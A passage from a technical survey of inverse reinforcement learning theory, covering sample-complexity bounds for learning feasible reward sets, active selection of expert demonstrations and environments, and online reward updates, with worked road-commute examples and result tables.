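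This second factor of S arises because the learner must learn all feasible rewards at once. For one fixed value function V, the learner only has to estimate the average of V over the next state, and the error is about 1/√n regardless of the number of states. If the estimate has to work for every V, the error is about √(S/n), because some V is high at exactly those states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli compared the estimated set with one reference reward at a time. Metelli and colleagues give the resulting bound, for endless tasks with discount factor γ, as γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), with only one factor of S.

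### Reaching a state before sampling it

In live episodes, the learner has to reach a state before it can sample there. If the best policy reaches a state in only one episode in a hundred, each sample from that state takes about a hundred episodes. If no policy can reach the state, the learner gets no samples from it. Accuracy in every state is therefore no longer a reasonable goal. Metelli and colleagues suggest measuring the average error over the states and actions that a policy visits, using the policy that makes this average largest.

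By this measure, states that are hard to reach matter less. Suppose a learner makes 10,000 trips toward a state and reaches it on 1% of them. Its 100 samples estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty outcome with a standard error of 0.05. If no policy reaches the state more often, this error contributes only 0.0005 to the average. In a state that the learner reaches on every trip, 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.005, which contributes in full. The learner can therefore work with few samples from a hard-to-reach state, provided it has looked for the best route there. Reward-free exploration aims to find such routes without knowing the dynamics or the reward.

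### AceIRL

In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) proposed AceIRL, which they describe as the first method for this setting with a bound on the number of samples. The learner moves through the environment and, in each state it visits, sees an action that the expert would take. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends one path. The expert might prefer the treasure at the end of another path but avoid it because it is hard to reach. The learner can only find out whether this is so by exploring that path.

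AceIRL keeps a margin of error for the reward of each state and action at each time step h:

Cₕ(s, a) = (H − h) × R × min{1, 2√(2ℓ/n)},

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the learner has tried the action there, and ℓ is a logarithmic factor. These margins define a confidence set of plausible rewards. To see how much the errors could matter in total, AceIRL works backward from the last step and computes

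Eₕ(s, a) = min{(H − h) × R, Cₕ(s, a) + Ê[max over a′ of Eₕ₊₁(s′, a′)]},

where Ê averages over the next state under the estimated dynamics. A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, treats the margins C as rewards and follows the policy that collects the most of them, which takes it to the places where the true reward is least certain. It stops when four times the largest E at the start is at most ε.

The full AceIRL algorithm makes two changes. First, it predicts how much a policy would shrink the margins over the next batch of episodes by adding the expected number of visits to n. Second, it no longer tries to reduce uncertainty about policies that are clearly bad. After each batch, it uses any IRL algorithm to pick one reward from the estimated feasible set, and keeps only the policies whose estimated return under that reward is within a tolerance of the best. The tolerance shrinks as the estimates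 improve. AceIRL then solves a convex optimization problem to find the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty about the remaining policies.

Lindner and colleagues bound the number of samples by the smaller of two expressions:

H⁵R²SA / ε² and (H⁴R²SA / ε²) × (ε′/g)².

Here ε′ is the accuracy before the last batch, and g is the gap between the best action and the next best, under the feasible reward closest to the estimate. The first expression also applies to the greedy version and matches their bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. The second can be much smaller if the expert's actions are much better than the alternatives.

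They tested AceIRL in small simulated environments and counted the samples each method needed to find a policy whose return was at least 60% of the way from the worst possible to the best. The table gives averages over 50 runs. AceIRL updated its exploration policy every 50 episodes in the first two environments and after every episode in the others.

| Environment | Simulator, uniform sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
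|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random environments | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

AceIRL clearly beats random exploration on Four Paths and Double Chain. It has no advantage on the gridworld, but random exploration already does almost as well as the simulator there, so a better strategy has little room to improve. The advantage on Four Paths also depends on frequent updates. With 200 episodes between updates, AceIRL needs 16,160 samples, which is within the noise of the number random exploration needs. The worst-case bounds are the same with and without a simulator, but AceIRL uses almost six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator on both Four Paths and Double Chain.

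The accuracy criterion in the version that Lindner and colleagues published at NeurIPS covers every state, including states that the learner may be unable to reach. A corrected version covers only where the learner starts. Zhao and colleagues found that the proof also omits a factor of S, because it does not make the estimate hold for every V at once. With this factor and R = 1, the first bound becomes H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, each containing H samples.

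### A distance of zero between different reward sets

Zhao and colleagues also object to the accuracy criterion. The criterion pairs each reward in the true feasible set with one in the estimated set. It then takes the policies that are optimal for the estimated reward in the estimated environment and measures how well they perform in the real environment under the true reward. Errors in the reward and the dynamics can cancel out. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distance under this criterion is zero whenever the learner has estimated the expert's policy correctly, however wrong its estimate of the dynamics is.

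At the fork with the same V and A as before, the true reward for turning right is 0.3 − p, which is −0.25 if p is 0.55. A learner that has never turned right assumes that p is 0, so it estimates this reward as 0.3. In its imagined environment, going right earns 0.3 in total and going left earns 0.5, so it goes left, which is also the best choice under the true reward. By AceIRL's criterion, there is no error. But an agent that plans with the estimated reward at the real fork calculates that going right is worth 0.3 + 0.55 = 0.85, so it goes right and gets only 0.3 under the true reward.

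Zhao and colleagues' metric compares the two rewards under the same policy in the real environment. The policy that always goes right has a value of 0.3 under one reward and 0.85 under the other, so the error is at least 0.55. In their example, every action leads to one state in the first environment and to a different state in the second, while the expert behaves identically in both. The distance between the two problems is 0 under AceIRL's criterion and at least 1 under Zhao and colleagues' metric.

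This matters less if the learner only needs to act well in the environment where it learned, and always uses the estimated reward with the estimated dynamics. But a learner with access to the expert's policy could satisfy AceIRL's criterion without exploring, which suggests that the criterion has more to do with imitation than with recovering rewards.

### Reward Learning with Exploration

Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), the online algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, meets the stricter criterion. It begins with a reward-free exploration method adapted from Li, Yan, Chen and Fan (2023). At each time step of the episode in turn, the method uses the transitions estimated so far to predict how often any policy would reach each state and action. It then runs a random mixture of policies that spreads its visits widely, and uses the results to estimate the transitions at that step. It ignores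 any action it has tried too few times in a given state.

Once it has estimates for the whole episode, it chooses a final mixture to serve as the behavior policy. This mixture approximately maximizes

Σ log[ 1/(KH) + d(s, a, h) ],

where d is the mixture's estimated visitation distribution, K is the number of episodes still to be run, and the sum covers all states, actions and time steps. Because of the logarithm, raising a frequency from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising another from 40% to 80%. The method therefore puts a lot of effort into places that are hard to reach.

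Suppose the mixture goes right at the fork with probability q. The frequencies of the right turn, the good state and the empty state are all proportional to q, and those of the left turn and the left state are 1 − q. If we ignore the small term 1/(KH), the sum is 3 log q + 2 log(1 − q) plus a constant. This is largest at q = 0.6, so the learner should go right on 60% of its trips.

This choice covers all policies equally well. A policy that always goes right has three visitation ratios of 1/0.6, and a policy that always goes left has two of 1/0.4. The ratios add up to 5 for both policies, so the concentrability coefficient C* is 5/8. C* was 3.75 for the first policy in the earlier log, which had one right turn in ten trips. In general, the sum of the ratios is at most on the order of HSA for every deterministic policy, so C* is at most on the order of A.

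The learner now runs the behavior policy for K episodes and records the expert's feedback in every state it visits. It then trims the data. For each state, action and time step, it keeps a random subset of the samples, no larger than a cautious forecast of the sample count from the exploration stage. The forecast is almost always lower than the actual count, so the number of samples kept does not depend on how the data collection went. The learner then passes the trimmed data to RLP, the pessimistic offline estimator from the previous section.

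### Online and offline rates

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, RLE needs on the order of

H⁴ × S × A × log N / ε²

episodes, again leaving out logarithms and a term that grows only as 1/ε. N has the same meaning as in the offline bound, so log N is about S when the estimate has to hold for every V. The only change from the offline formula is that A replaces C*. The guarantee is also stronger: the error is at most ε for every policy, whereas the offline theorem covers only policies whose coefficient is at most C*. As before, the estimate never exceeds the true reward.

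The table compares the two bounds for H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, with log N set to S.

| Setting | Bound | Episodes, before constants and logarithms | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, C* = 1 | H⁴S²C*/ε² | 4 × 10⁶/ε² | Those with a coefficient of at most 1 |
| Offline, C* = 50 | H⁴S²C*/ε² | 2 × 10⁸/ε² | Those with a coefficient of at most 50 |
| Online | H⁴S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁷/ε² | All |

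The offline bound is five times smaller than the online one when the log covers the policy of interest well, and ten times larger when it covers it poorly. The two bounds are equal when C* = A. Since RLE ends with an offline algorithm, a fixed log with equally good coverage would work just as well. The advantage of online learning is that the learner can collect such a log itself instead of relying on someone else's choice of behavior policy.

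These figures only show how the bounds scale. The online theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is 10⁻²¹ here, and at that accuracy the formula gives 2 × 10⁴⁹ episodes. One reason ε must be so small is that the number of exploration episodes grows with √K but is multiplied by very large factors. In this example, exploration takes more episodes than data collection until K reaches about 10²⁵.

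The online problem has a lower bound of H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² episodes, so at least the dependence on ε is unavoidable. In the example, the lower bound is 40 times smaller than the upper bound.

For very small ε, having to travel to states doesn't worsen the rate compared with uniform sampling, although the online guarantee no longer covers states that the learner cannot reach. Metelli and colleagues showed that if an estimated reward is within ε of the true one everywhere, a policy that is optimal for the estimate loses at most about 2Hε under the true reward. To keep this loss near ε, uniform sampling must therefore estimate rewards H times more accurately, which raises its bound to about H⁵S²A/ε² samples. Each episode contains H transitions, so this matches RLE's bound of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes.

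### Why feasible sets fail in large state spaces

These bounds all grow with the number of states, which makes them useless when there are millions of states or a continuum. Reinforcement learning theorists often deal with this by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities and rewards are linear combinations of d known features. The amount of data needed to learn a good policy for a given reward then depends on d, not on the number of states. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough to learn the feasible set.

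Suppose a driver starts from one of a million addresses and takes either the highway or a back road. The only feature marks the highway, so the reward is θ for the highway and 0 for the back road, regardless of the address. If the driver always takes the highway, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the driver takes the back road from just one address and the highway from all the others, only θ = 0 is feasible, because the one address rules out positive values and the others rule out negative values. A learner that has not queried every address cannot tell which of these sets is correct.

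The theorem is that some problems require at least S expert queries, even with a generative model and a deterministic expert. Linearity restricts the dynamics and the reward, but not what the expert does in each state. Lazzati and colleagues note that if the learner already knows the expert's policy in every state, it can again learn the feasible set with an amount of data that does not depend on S.

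Their graded score avoids this difficulty by measuring how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return. With θ = 1 and all addresses equally likely, one trip on the back road lowers the driver's average return by 0.000001. The score rises from 0 by the same amount, which a learner that accepts small errors can ignore.

A low score shows that a reward is consistent with the behavior, but many very different rewards can have a low score. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, someone eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a shortfall of 0.01. If the cake and the soup swap rewards, the shortfall is still 0.01, because the choice of the muffin doesn't show how the other two compare.

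### CATY-IRL and CATY-OFF-IRL

Lazzati and colleagues turn IRL into a classification problem. The user proposes a reward and a threshold, and the algorithm decides whether the shortfall is below the threshold. If its estimate of the shortfall is accurate to within ε, lowering the threshold by ε prevents it from accepting a reward it should reject, and raising the threshold by ε prevents the opposite mistake.

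The online algorithm CATY-IRL starts with a fixed set of expert demonstrations and collects no more. It explores only to learn the dynamics, using an existing reward-free exploration method. To score a reward, it computes the best possible return in the estimated environment and subtracts the average total reward over the expert's trips. Unlike RLE and AceIRL, it doesn't require knowing what the expert would do in each state. At the fork, under the original reward of 0.5, 1 and 0, every expert trip earns 0.5. If exploration gives an estimate of 0.55 for p, the score is 0.05.

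For a single proposed reward, Hoeffding's inequality gives (2H²/ε²) × ln(4/δ) expert trips, regardless of the size of the environment. With H = 10, returns between −10 and 10, an ε of 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 877 trips. For 1,000 proposed rewards, the number rises only to about 2,260. For all possible rewards at once, the estimate has to hold for each of the 2^(SAH) reward tables of +1s and −1s. With 20 states and 5 actions, the same inequality then gives about 140,000 trips.

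Exploration takes at most on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues report a matching lower bound for an optimal expert and a large set of candidate rewards. With only a few candidates, exploring separately for each one takes fewer episodes. In the example with 20 states, this holds for up to about four candidates, ignoring constants. In a linear Markov decision process, the bounds are about H³d × log(1/δ)/ε² expert trips and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, regardless of the number of states.

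The same bounds apply to an imperfect expert, provided the learner knows a range that contains the expert's true shortfall. The score then measures how far the shortfall under the proposed reward lies outside that range.

Without exploration, the data may not determine the score, as the previous section showed for a log of only the expert's trips. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define a best and a worst score, the lowest and highest values possible under any dynamics consistent with the behavior policy's coverage. At the fork, with only expert trips and the original reward, the best score is 0 and the worst is 0.5. If the log also contains enough right turns to establish that p is 0.55, both scores are 0.05.

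For their offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, the bound on the number of episodes in the behavior log is on the order of

H⁴ × log(1/δ) × (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × d_min),

where d_min is the frequency of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the behavior policy can reach. If the log covers all SA pairs of state and action at every time step, d_min is at most 1/(SA). The offline bound is then at least H × log(1/δ) times the online one, or about 30 times in the example with H = 10 and 95% confidence. A log that covers fewer pairs can have a larger d_min and so a smaller bound, but the best and worst scores may then be far apart, and more episodes from the same behavior policy will not bring them closer together.

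## Theorems and tests on choosing which demonstrations to request

Exploring the environment reduces a learner's uncertainty about what actions lead to, but only the expert's choices give evidence about what the expert prefers, and the learner can get that evidence by questioning the expert. A learner that has crossed the toll bridge on a thousand evenings knows how often it jams, but not whether the driver minds the jams or the toll. One answer per state reveals an optimal action if the expert never errs. If the expert sometimes errs, the learner needs many answers, and some questions are much more informative than others.

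Most work on choosing questions uses Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. The learner gives each candidate reward a probability. It usually assumes that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the total reward from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the expert chooses better actions. After each answer, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an expert with that reward would give that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

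Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the transition probabilities cancel out of this update because they are the same under every candidate. But the learner still needs them to compute Q, so the guarantees below assume known dynamics.

### An informative question

Suppose three candidates remain, each with a probability of one third. They are the weights from the first section that all predict the valley road on 65% of evenings. The first driver minds only time (−1.25 per ten minutes), the second minds only tolls (−0.625 each), and the third minds both (−0.25 per ten minutes and −0.5 per toll). The learner may ask how the driver would go home from one of four places:

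| Start | Road in question | Time only | Both | Toll only | Uncertainty of the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Valley road, instead of the bridge | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.933 | 0 |
| Airport | One of two free 30-minute roads | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gym | Free 20-minute road, instead of a free 30-minute one | 78% | 56% | 50% | 0.963 | 0.045 |
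| Station | 20-minute toll road, instead of a free 30-minute one | 78% | 44% | 35% | 0.999 | 0.103 |

The information gain is the uncertainty of the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. The question about the station has the highest information gain. If the driver takes the toll road, the probabilities become 50%, 28% and 22%. If not, they become 16%, 39% and 45%. Because the expert is so noisy, one answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward only slightly. That uncertainty starts at 1.58 bits, so removing all of it would take at least 16 evenings at the station.

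### From single states to whole trajectories

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009 with a rule that queries the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. This can waste queries on states where the best action is already known. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one state has a known best action, but the reward for that action could be 5 or 7. The rule queries this state because it scores 1 bit, while another state, where the best action is unknown, scores 0.86.

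Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finite list of N candidate rewards, each with a probability. An action's support in a state is the total probability of the candidates that make it optimal there. The learner requests the expert's action in the state where the best-supported action has the least support. It then lowers the probabilities of the candidates under which the expert's action is not optimal, but does not rule them out, because the expert may have erred.

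Under some conditions on the list, they prove that the learner identifies the right candidate with probability at least 1 − δ after

(1/λ) × ln(N/δ)

answers. The rate λ depends on the expert's errors and on how well the questions divide the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 5% of the time, the learner assumes 20%, and the questions divide the candidates well. Then λ is 0.14, and for 95% confidence the learner needs 71 answers for a thousand candidates and 120 for a million. The theorem requires the learner to overestimate the error rate. If it assumed exactly 5%, λ would be zero and the bound would be useless.

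The savings depend on a restricted list. In a finite environment, every assignment of actions to states is optimal for some reward. If the list includes all these assignments, an answer in one state gives no information about other states. Melo and Lopes conclude that choosing questions brings only a negligible improvement in that case.

People often find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated situations. In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park therefore had the learner request whole trajectories, beginning at the state from which it expects the actions along the way to be most uncertain. In the table, a learner using this rule would choose the airport every time and learn nothing. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studied how to choose trajectories within a fixed environment, and the PAC paper added a guarantee.

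### A guarantee for noisy experts

PAC-EIG, the rule of Bajgar and colleagues, starts from the policy that the learner would currently use, called the apprentice. For every state and alternative action, it classes the loss from following the apprentice as none, small or large. It then requests a trajectory from the starting state that should give the most information about these classes. A second rule, Reward-EIG, measures information about the reward itself, as in the table. The two rules give different values to the question about the gym. PAC-EIG gives it a value of zero because the faster road is at least as good as the other under all three rewards, so the apprentice loses nothing by taking it.

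The goal is an apprentice whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. If no policy meets this goal, there must be a state where the apprentice's action has at least a δ/S chance of being clearly worse than the best action. The expert would act differently there depending on whether the apprentice is right, so an answer gives a minimum amount of information. The total uncertainty is finite, so the learner must reach the goal eventually. The expected number of questions is at most

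4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where γ is again the discount factor. The proof is for questions about single states, but a trajectory gives at least as much information as its first action. The probability 1 − δ refers to the learner's own beliefs, so the guarantee also depends on a sensible prior and the right value of β.

With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion requests. In practice the rule needs far fewer. On random 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting cells, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often met the goal for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 requests. The unweighted version did no better than Reward-EIG or an earlier rule, ActiveVaR, which requests demonstrations where the apprentice risks the largest loss. On 8 × 8 grids where every cell could be the start, ActiveVaR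 roughly matched the new rules. The new rules clearly outperformed Kweon's rule on a grid with a jail cell that has no way out. Kweon's rule kept requesting demonstrations from the jail, while both new rules found an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 runs.

These experiments drew samples from the posterior, which is too slow for large problems. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to approximate the posterior over Q. On 8 × 8 grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier approximation. With up to 30 requests, the new method nearly matched posterior sampling, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, choosing which demonstrations to request gave substantially better policies than requesting them at random. The method has no proven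 bound on the number of requests it needs, but it extends active IRL beyond small tabular problems.

### Why the dynamics have to change

Observing more evenings that start at the office cannot distinguish the three candidate rewards, because all three predict the same behavior there. A different starting point helps in this case, but it would not help if the rewards differed only by potential shaping. Such shaping leaves behavior unchanged from every starting point in the same environment. In the shaping example from the first section, a noisy driver (with β = 1) takes the widened bridge on 27% of evenings under the original reward and on 98% under the shaped one. One evening when the driver avoids that bridge therefore favors the original reward by about 40 to 1.

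In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner can redesign a maze between demonstrations. The maze has three goals, and in a fixed layout the expert only visits the nearest one. The algorithm looks for the layout where the best policy under the learner's current beliefs about the reward would lose the most, on average, compared with policies that knew the reward. After three layouts, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals. Neither a fixed maze nor random layouts revealed all three, and some random layouts had no route to any goal.

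Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested continuous control tasks. They collected 50 demonstrations per method and scored the learned rewards in new environments, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the scores were 34 with one environment, 56 with random environments and 52 with chosen ones, so the benefit came from using several environments rather than from choosing them. In a continuous maze the scores were 52, 53 and 71, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the environments. They prove no bound on the number of demonstrations needed.

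### Selecting dynamics by information gain

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound. The learner has a finite set of environments that share a reward but differ in dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one environment and receives m expert trajectories from it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy from the first section. The learner fits the weights by minimizing the loss from that section, summed over all rounds.

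The curvature of this loss shows which changes in the weights an environment can reveal. For a choice between two roads, the curvature in direction v is

q(1 − q) × (d · v)²,

where q is the probability of taking the first road and d is the difference between the roads' average features. The three candidates all lie along the direction v = (2, −1), since a weaker dislike of delay can make up for a stronger dislike of tolls. The valley road takes half a unit less time than the old bridge and costs one toll less, so d = (−0.5, −1) and d · v = 0. No number of evenings on these roads can distinguish the candidates. Compared with the widened bridge, the valley road takes one unit more, so d = (1, −1) and d · v = 3.

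The information gain of an environment P is here defined as

g(P) = max over v of [curvature of P along v ÷ total curvature collected so far along v],

where v ranges over the directions that the available environments can reveal. The active rule picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. Suppose the learner can choose among ten road layouts, nine of which behave like the old bridge while the tenth has the widened bridge. After 100 evenings of taking the layouts in turn, it has seen the widened bridge 10 times, and the gain there is 1/10. The active rule treats the nine equivalent layouts as one and spends half the evenings on the widened bridge, so both gains fall to 1/50.

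Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss in each environment is at most proportional to its gain. With the active rule, the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most on the order of

d* × D / (n × m),

leaving out logarithms. D is the number of independent directions that the environments can reveal together, and d* is a measure of noise that is at least proportional to D. The number of environments does not appear. For taking the environments in turn, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of D, which is 10 instead of 2 in the road example.

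Halving this loss takes twice as many demonstrations, whereas under the 1/ε² bounds of earlier sections it takes four times as many. The error in the weights shrinks only as 1/√n, but near the optimum the lost return grows with the square of that error, and the learner doesn't have to estimate the dynamics.

In an environment outside the set, the bound has an additional term for directions that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term.

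### The warm-up and the experiments

The curvature depends on the weights that the learner is trying to find, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up, taking the environments in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the selection. The number of environments affects only the length of this phase, but the required length grows steeply with the horizon. With the experiments' settings (H = 100 and one trajectory per round), meeting the theorem's condition would take more than 800,000 demonstrations, even with only one direction to learn. The experiments used 100 demonstrations and simply set the warm-up to a third of them.

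The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose among ten different dynamics, and Villin and colleagues then tested the reward it inferred on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss on the new dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the uniform sets, all pairs of training environments differed to a similar degree, while in the uneven sets some environments were much more distinctive than others.

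| Method | Uniform sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' criterion | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection helps most when the environments are uneven. When they were all equivalent, every method performed similarly. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than behavior cloning, so inferring a reward gave no advantage until the learner had seen the expert act under several dynamics.

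Active selection reduced the number of demonstrations needed most in a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. This result is the "up to five times fewer" in the paper's summary, but the variant that achieved it omits the warm-up that the theorem requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In the uneven sets, a warm-up of a third of the budget raised the final loss on the training environments by about 15%.

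Villin and colleagues also tested a version that selects all the environments before collecting any demonstrations. With one of their selection criteria, its loss on new dynamics in the uneven sets was 12.64, compared with 12.40 when the learner could adapt its choices to the expert's behavior. So most of the benefit in this test came from a good mix of environments, which a designer could plan before collecting a fixed dataset.

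### What the expert has to be able to do

Assuming a linear reward did not limit these experiments, because each state-action pair had its own weight. In larger problems, someone would have to supply suitable features. Villin and colleagues suggest taking them from the last hidden layer of a neural network, but have not tested this.

They also assume that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert is more consistent than the learner believes, the learner infers weights that are too large. This changes how often the learned policy takes the worse road, but not which road is best. The resulting error grows with the square of the relative mismatch when the mismatch is small, and more demonstrations do not remove it. The theory does not cover a perfectly consistent expert, because the constants grow without limit.

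The hardest assumption to meet with people may be that the expert acts equally well under any dynamics the learner selects. All the experts in these experiments were computed policies with full knowledge of each maze. The active rule often selected mazes with no route to any goal, where such an expert moves at random and so reveals that the reachable squares are equally good. A person in an unfamiliar maze would probably search for a route first, and the learner could mistake the search for a preference. The dynamics also have to be easy to change. Villin and colleagues mention robotics labs that vary the friction or mass of objects, and driving simulators that vary road conditions. A researcher studying real commuters would usually have to wait for the city to change the roads, for example by widening a bridge.

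## Regret bounds and tests for rewards updated as data arrive

A streaming learner, such as a phone app, can keep a current estimate of what each commuter wants without refitting to the whole log after every trip. Over 10,000 trips, refitting each time would process about 50 million records in total, compared with 10,000 for one update per trip. The learner can also store much less, because the maximum-entropy gradient depends on the demonstrations only through their average features. In the commute example, two averages and a count can replace a log of any length.

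Receiving data as a stream does not improve its coverage, so the methods in this section rely on known dynamics, a simulator, or choices whose options the learner can see in full.

### One update per action

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, keep only the latest observation and the current reward weights θ. They assume the same kind of noisy expert as Bayesian IRL, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). When the expert takes action a in state s, the update is

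θ ← θ + α × β × [∇Q(s, a) − Σ P(a′) ∇Q(s, a′)],

where α is the step size, P(a′) is the predicted probability of action a′, and ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to the weights. On the commute, with α = β = 1 and weights of zero, one evening on the valley road moves the weights to (−0.25, −0.5), just as the batch update did in the first section. An evening on the bridge would move them to (0.25, 0.5).

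∇Q is hard to compute because Q includes the value of the best action in the next state, and a maximum has no well-defined slope where two actions tie. One of Li and Burdick's two solutions replaces the maximum with the smooth expression log(Σ exp(kQ))/k. This exceeds the true maximum by at most log(A)/k, where A is the number of actions, which is 0.014 for four actions and their setting of k = 100. Its slope is a weighted average of the slopes for the individual actions, with most of the weight on the best one. The learner can therefore compute ∇Q by working backward through the states, much as it computes Q. Li and Burdick call this method Bellman gradient iteration.

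The method can get stuck in a local optimum, so the main tests ran it in parallel from 30 random starting points and used the weights with the highest likelihood. For each starting point, the method has to solve the planning problem again after every observed action, so it saves more memory than computation.

On two simulated grids, the correlation between the learned and true rewards rose over 150,000 observed actions. Li and Burdick moved the simulated agent to a random state every three observations, which gave the learner better coverage of the states than an undisturbed stream would. They did not compare the result with a refit on the full log, so it is unclear how much accuracy the updates lose.

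### Learning in sessions

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) does make this comparison. Its incremental IRL method learns in sessions, each starting from the previous estimate and using only the demonstrations that have arrived since. The learner stops when the log-likelihood of the demonstrations changes by no more than a chosen amount from one session to the next. A second stopping rule is based on how much closer the learned policy's value has come to the expert's, but it requires knowing the expert's policy, so it is only useful for testing. Meeting the first rule means that the estimate has settled, but very different rewards may still fit the data equally well.

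Their method matches feature averages, as in maximum-entropy IRL. If n old trajectories have an average of μ_old and m new ones have an average of μ_new, the combined average is

(n × μ_old + m × μ_new) / (n + m).

The incremental average is exact when trajectories are fully observable. If parts of a trajectory are hidden, the learner fills them in with their expected values under its current weights. A batch method can recompute all of these estimates whenever the weights change, but the incremental method keeps the old average, which includes estimates made under earlier, worse weights.

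For fully observed data, Arora and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood under the learned weights falls short of that under the expert's true weights by at most ε, except with probability

δ = 2K × exp(−nε²(1 − γ)² / (2K²)),

where n is now the total number of trajectories, K is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With six features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, 95% confidence takes about 39,000 trajectories. The number of sessions does not appear in the formula, so the bound gives the incremental method no saving in data.

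The experiment simulated a robot that watched two guards patrol a hallway and then had to reach a goal without being seen. The robot saw only part of their route in some runs and all of it in others. With enough data, the incremental method learned about as accurately as the batch method and ran up to four times faster. When the robot could see the whole route, it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs with the incremental method and in at most 40% with the batch method.

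The batch method timed out in more than half the runs when most of the route was hidden, but in only 10% when all of it was visible. Timeouts therefore cannot explain the whole difference of at least 25 percentage points in the fully visible case, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other factors play a role. The rewards were no more accurate, so the advantage came from speed under a deadline.

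### Updating before the trip is over

Sometimes waiting for even one complete trajectory takes too long. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of inferring where a gunman is heading in time to evacuate people. Its learner updates the reward after every step of a single ongoing trajectory.

The obvious approach compares the expert's steps so far with the same number of steps under the learned policy. Suppose a driver has just turned onto the valley road and the learner's weights are still zero. The driver has paid no toll, compared with an average of 0.5 under the learned policy, and neither has spent any time on the road. The update to the time and toll weights is therefore (0, −0.5), so the learner infers that the driver dislikes tolls but learns nothing about time.

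Liu and Zhu instead complete the expert's trajectory by simulating the learned policy from the current state, then compare it with a trajectory simulated from the start. Completing the trajectory adds the 30 minutes remaining on the valley road, so the update becomes (−0.25, −0.5), the same as for a finished trip.

One trajectory contains little data, so they also penalize weights that are far from a prior θ̄, which they learn from experts with other rewards in the same environment. The loss at step t is

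Lₜ(θ) = γᵗ × [−log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²],

where π_θ is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward with weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the prior.

Ordinary regret would compare the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed θ. If the reward is a neural network, the loss can have many local minima, and finding the best θ may be infeasible. Liu and Zhu therefore use local regret,

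Σₜ ‖ (1/(t + 1)) × Σᵢ≤ₜ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ) ‖²,

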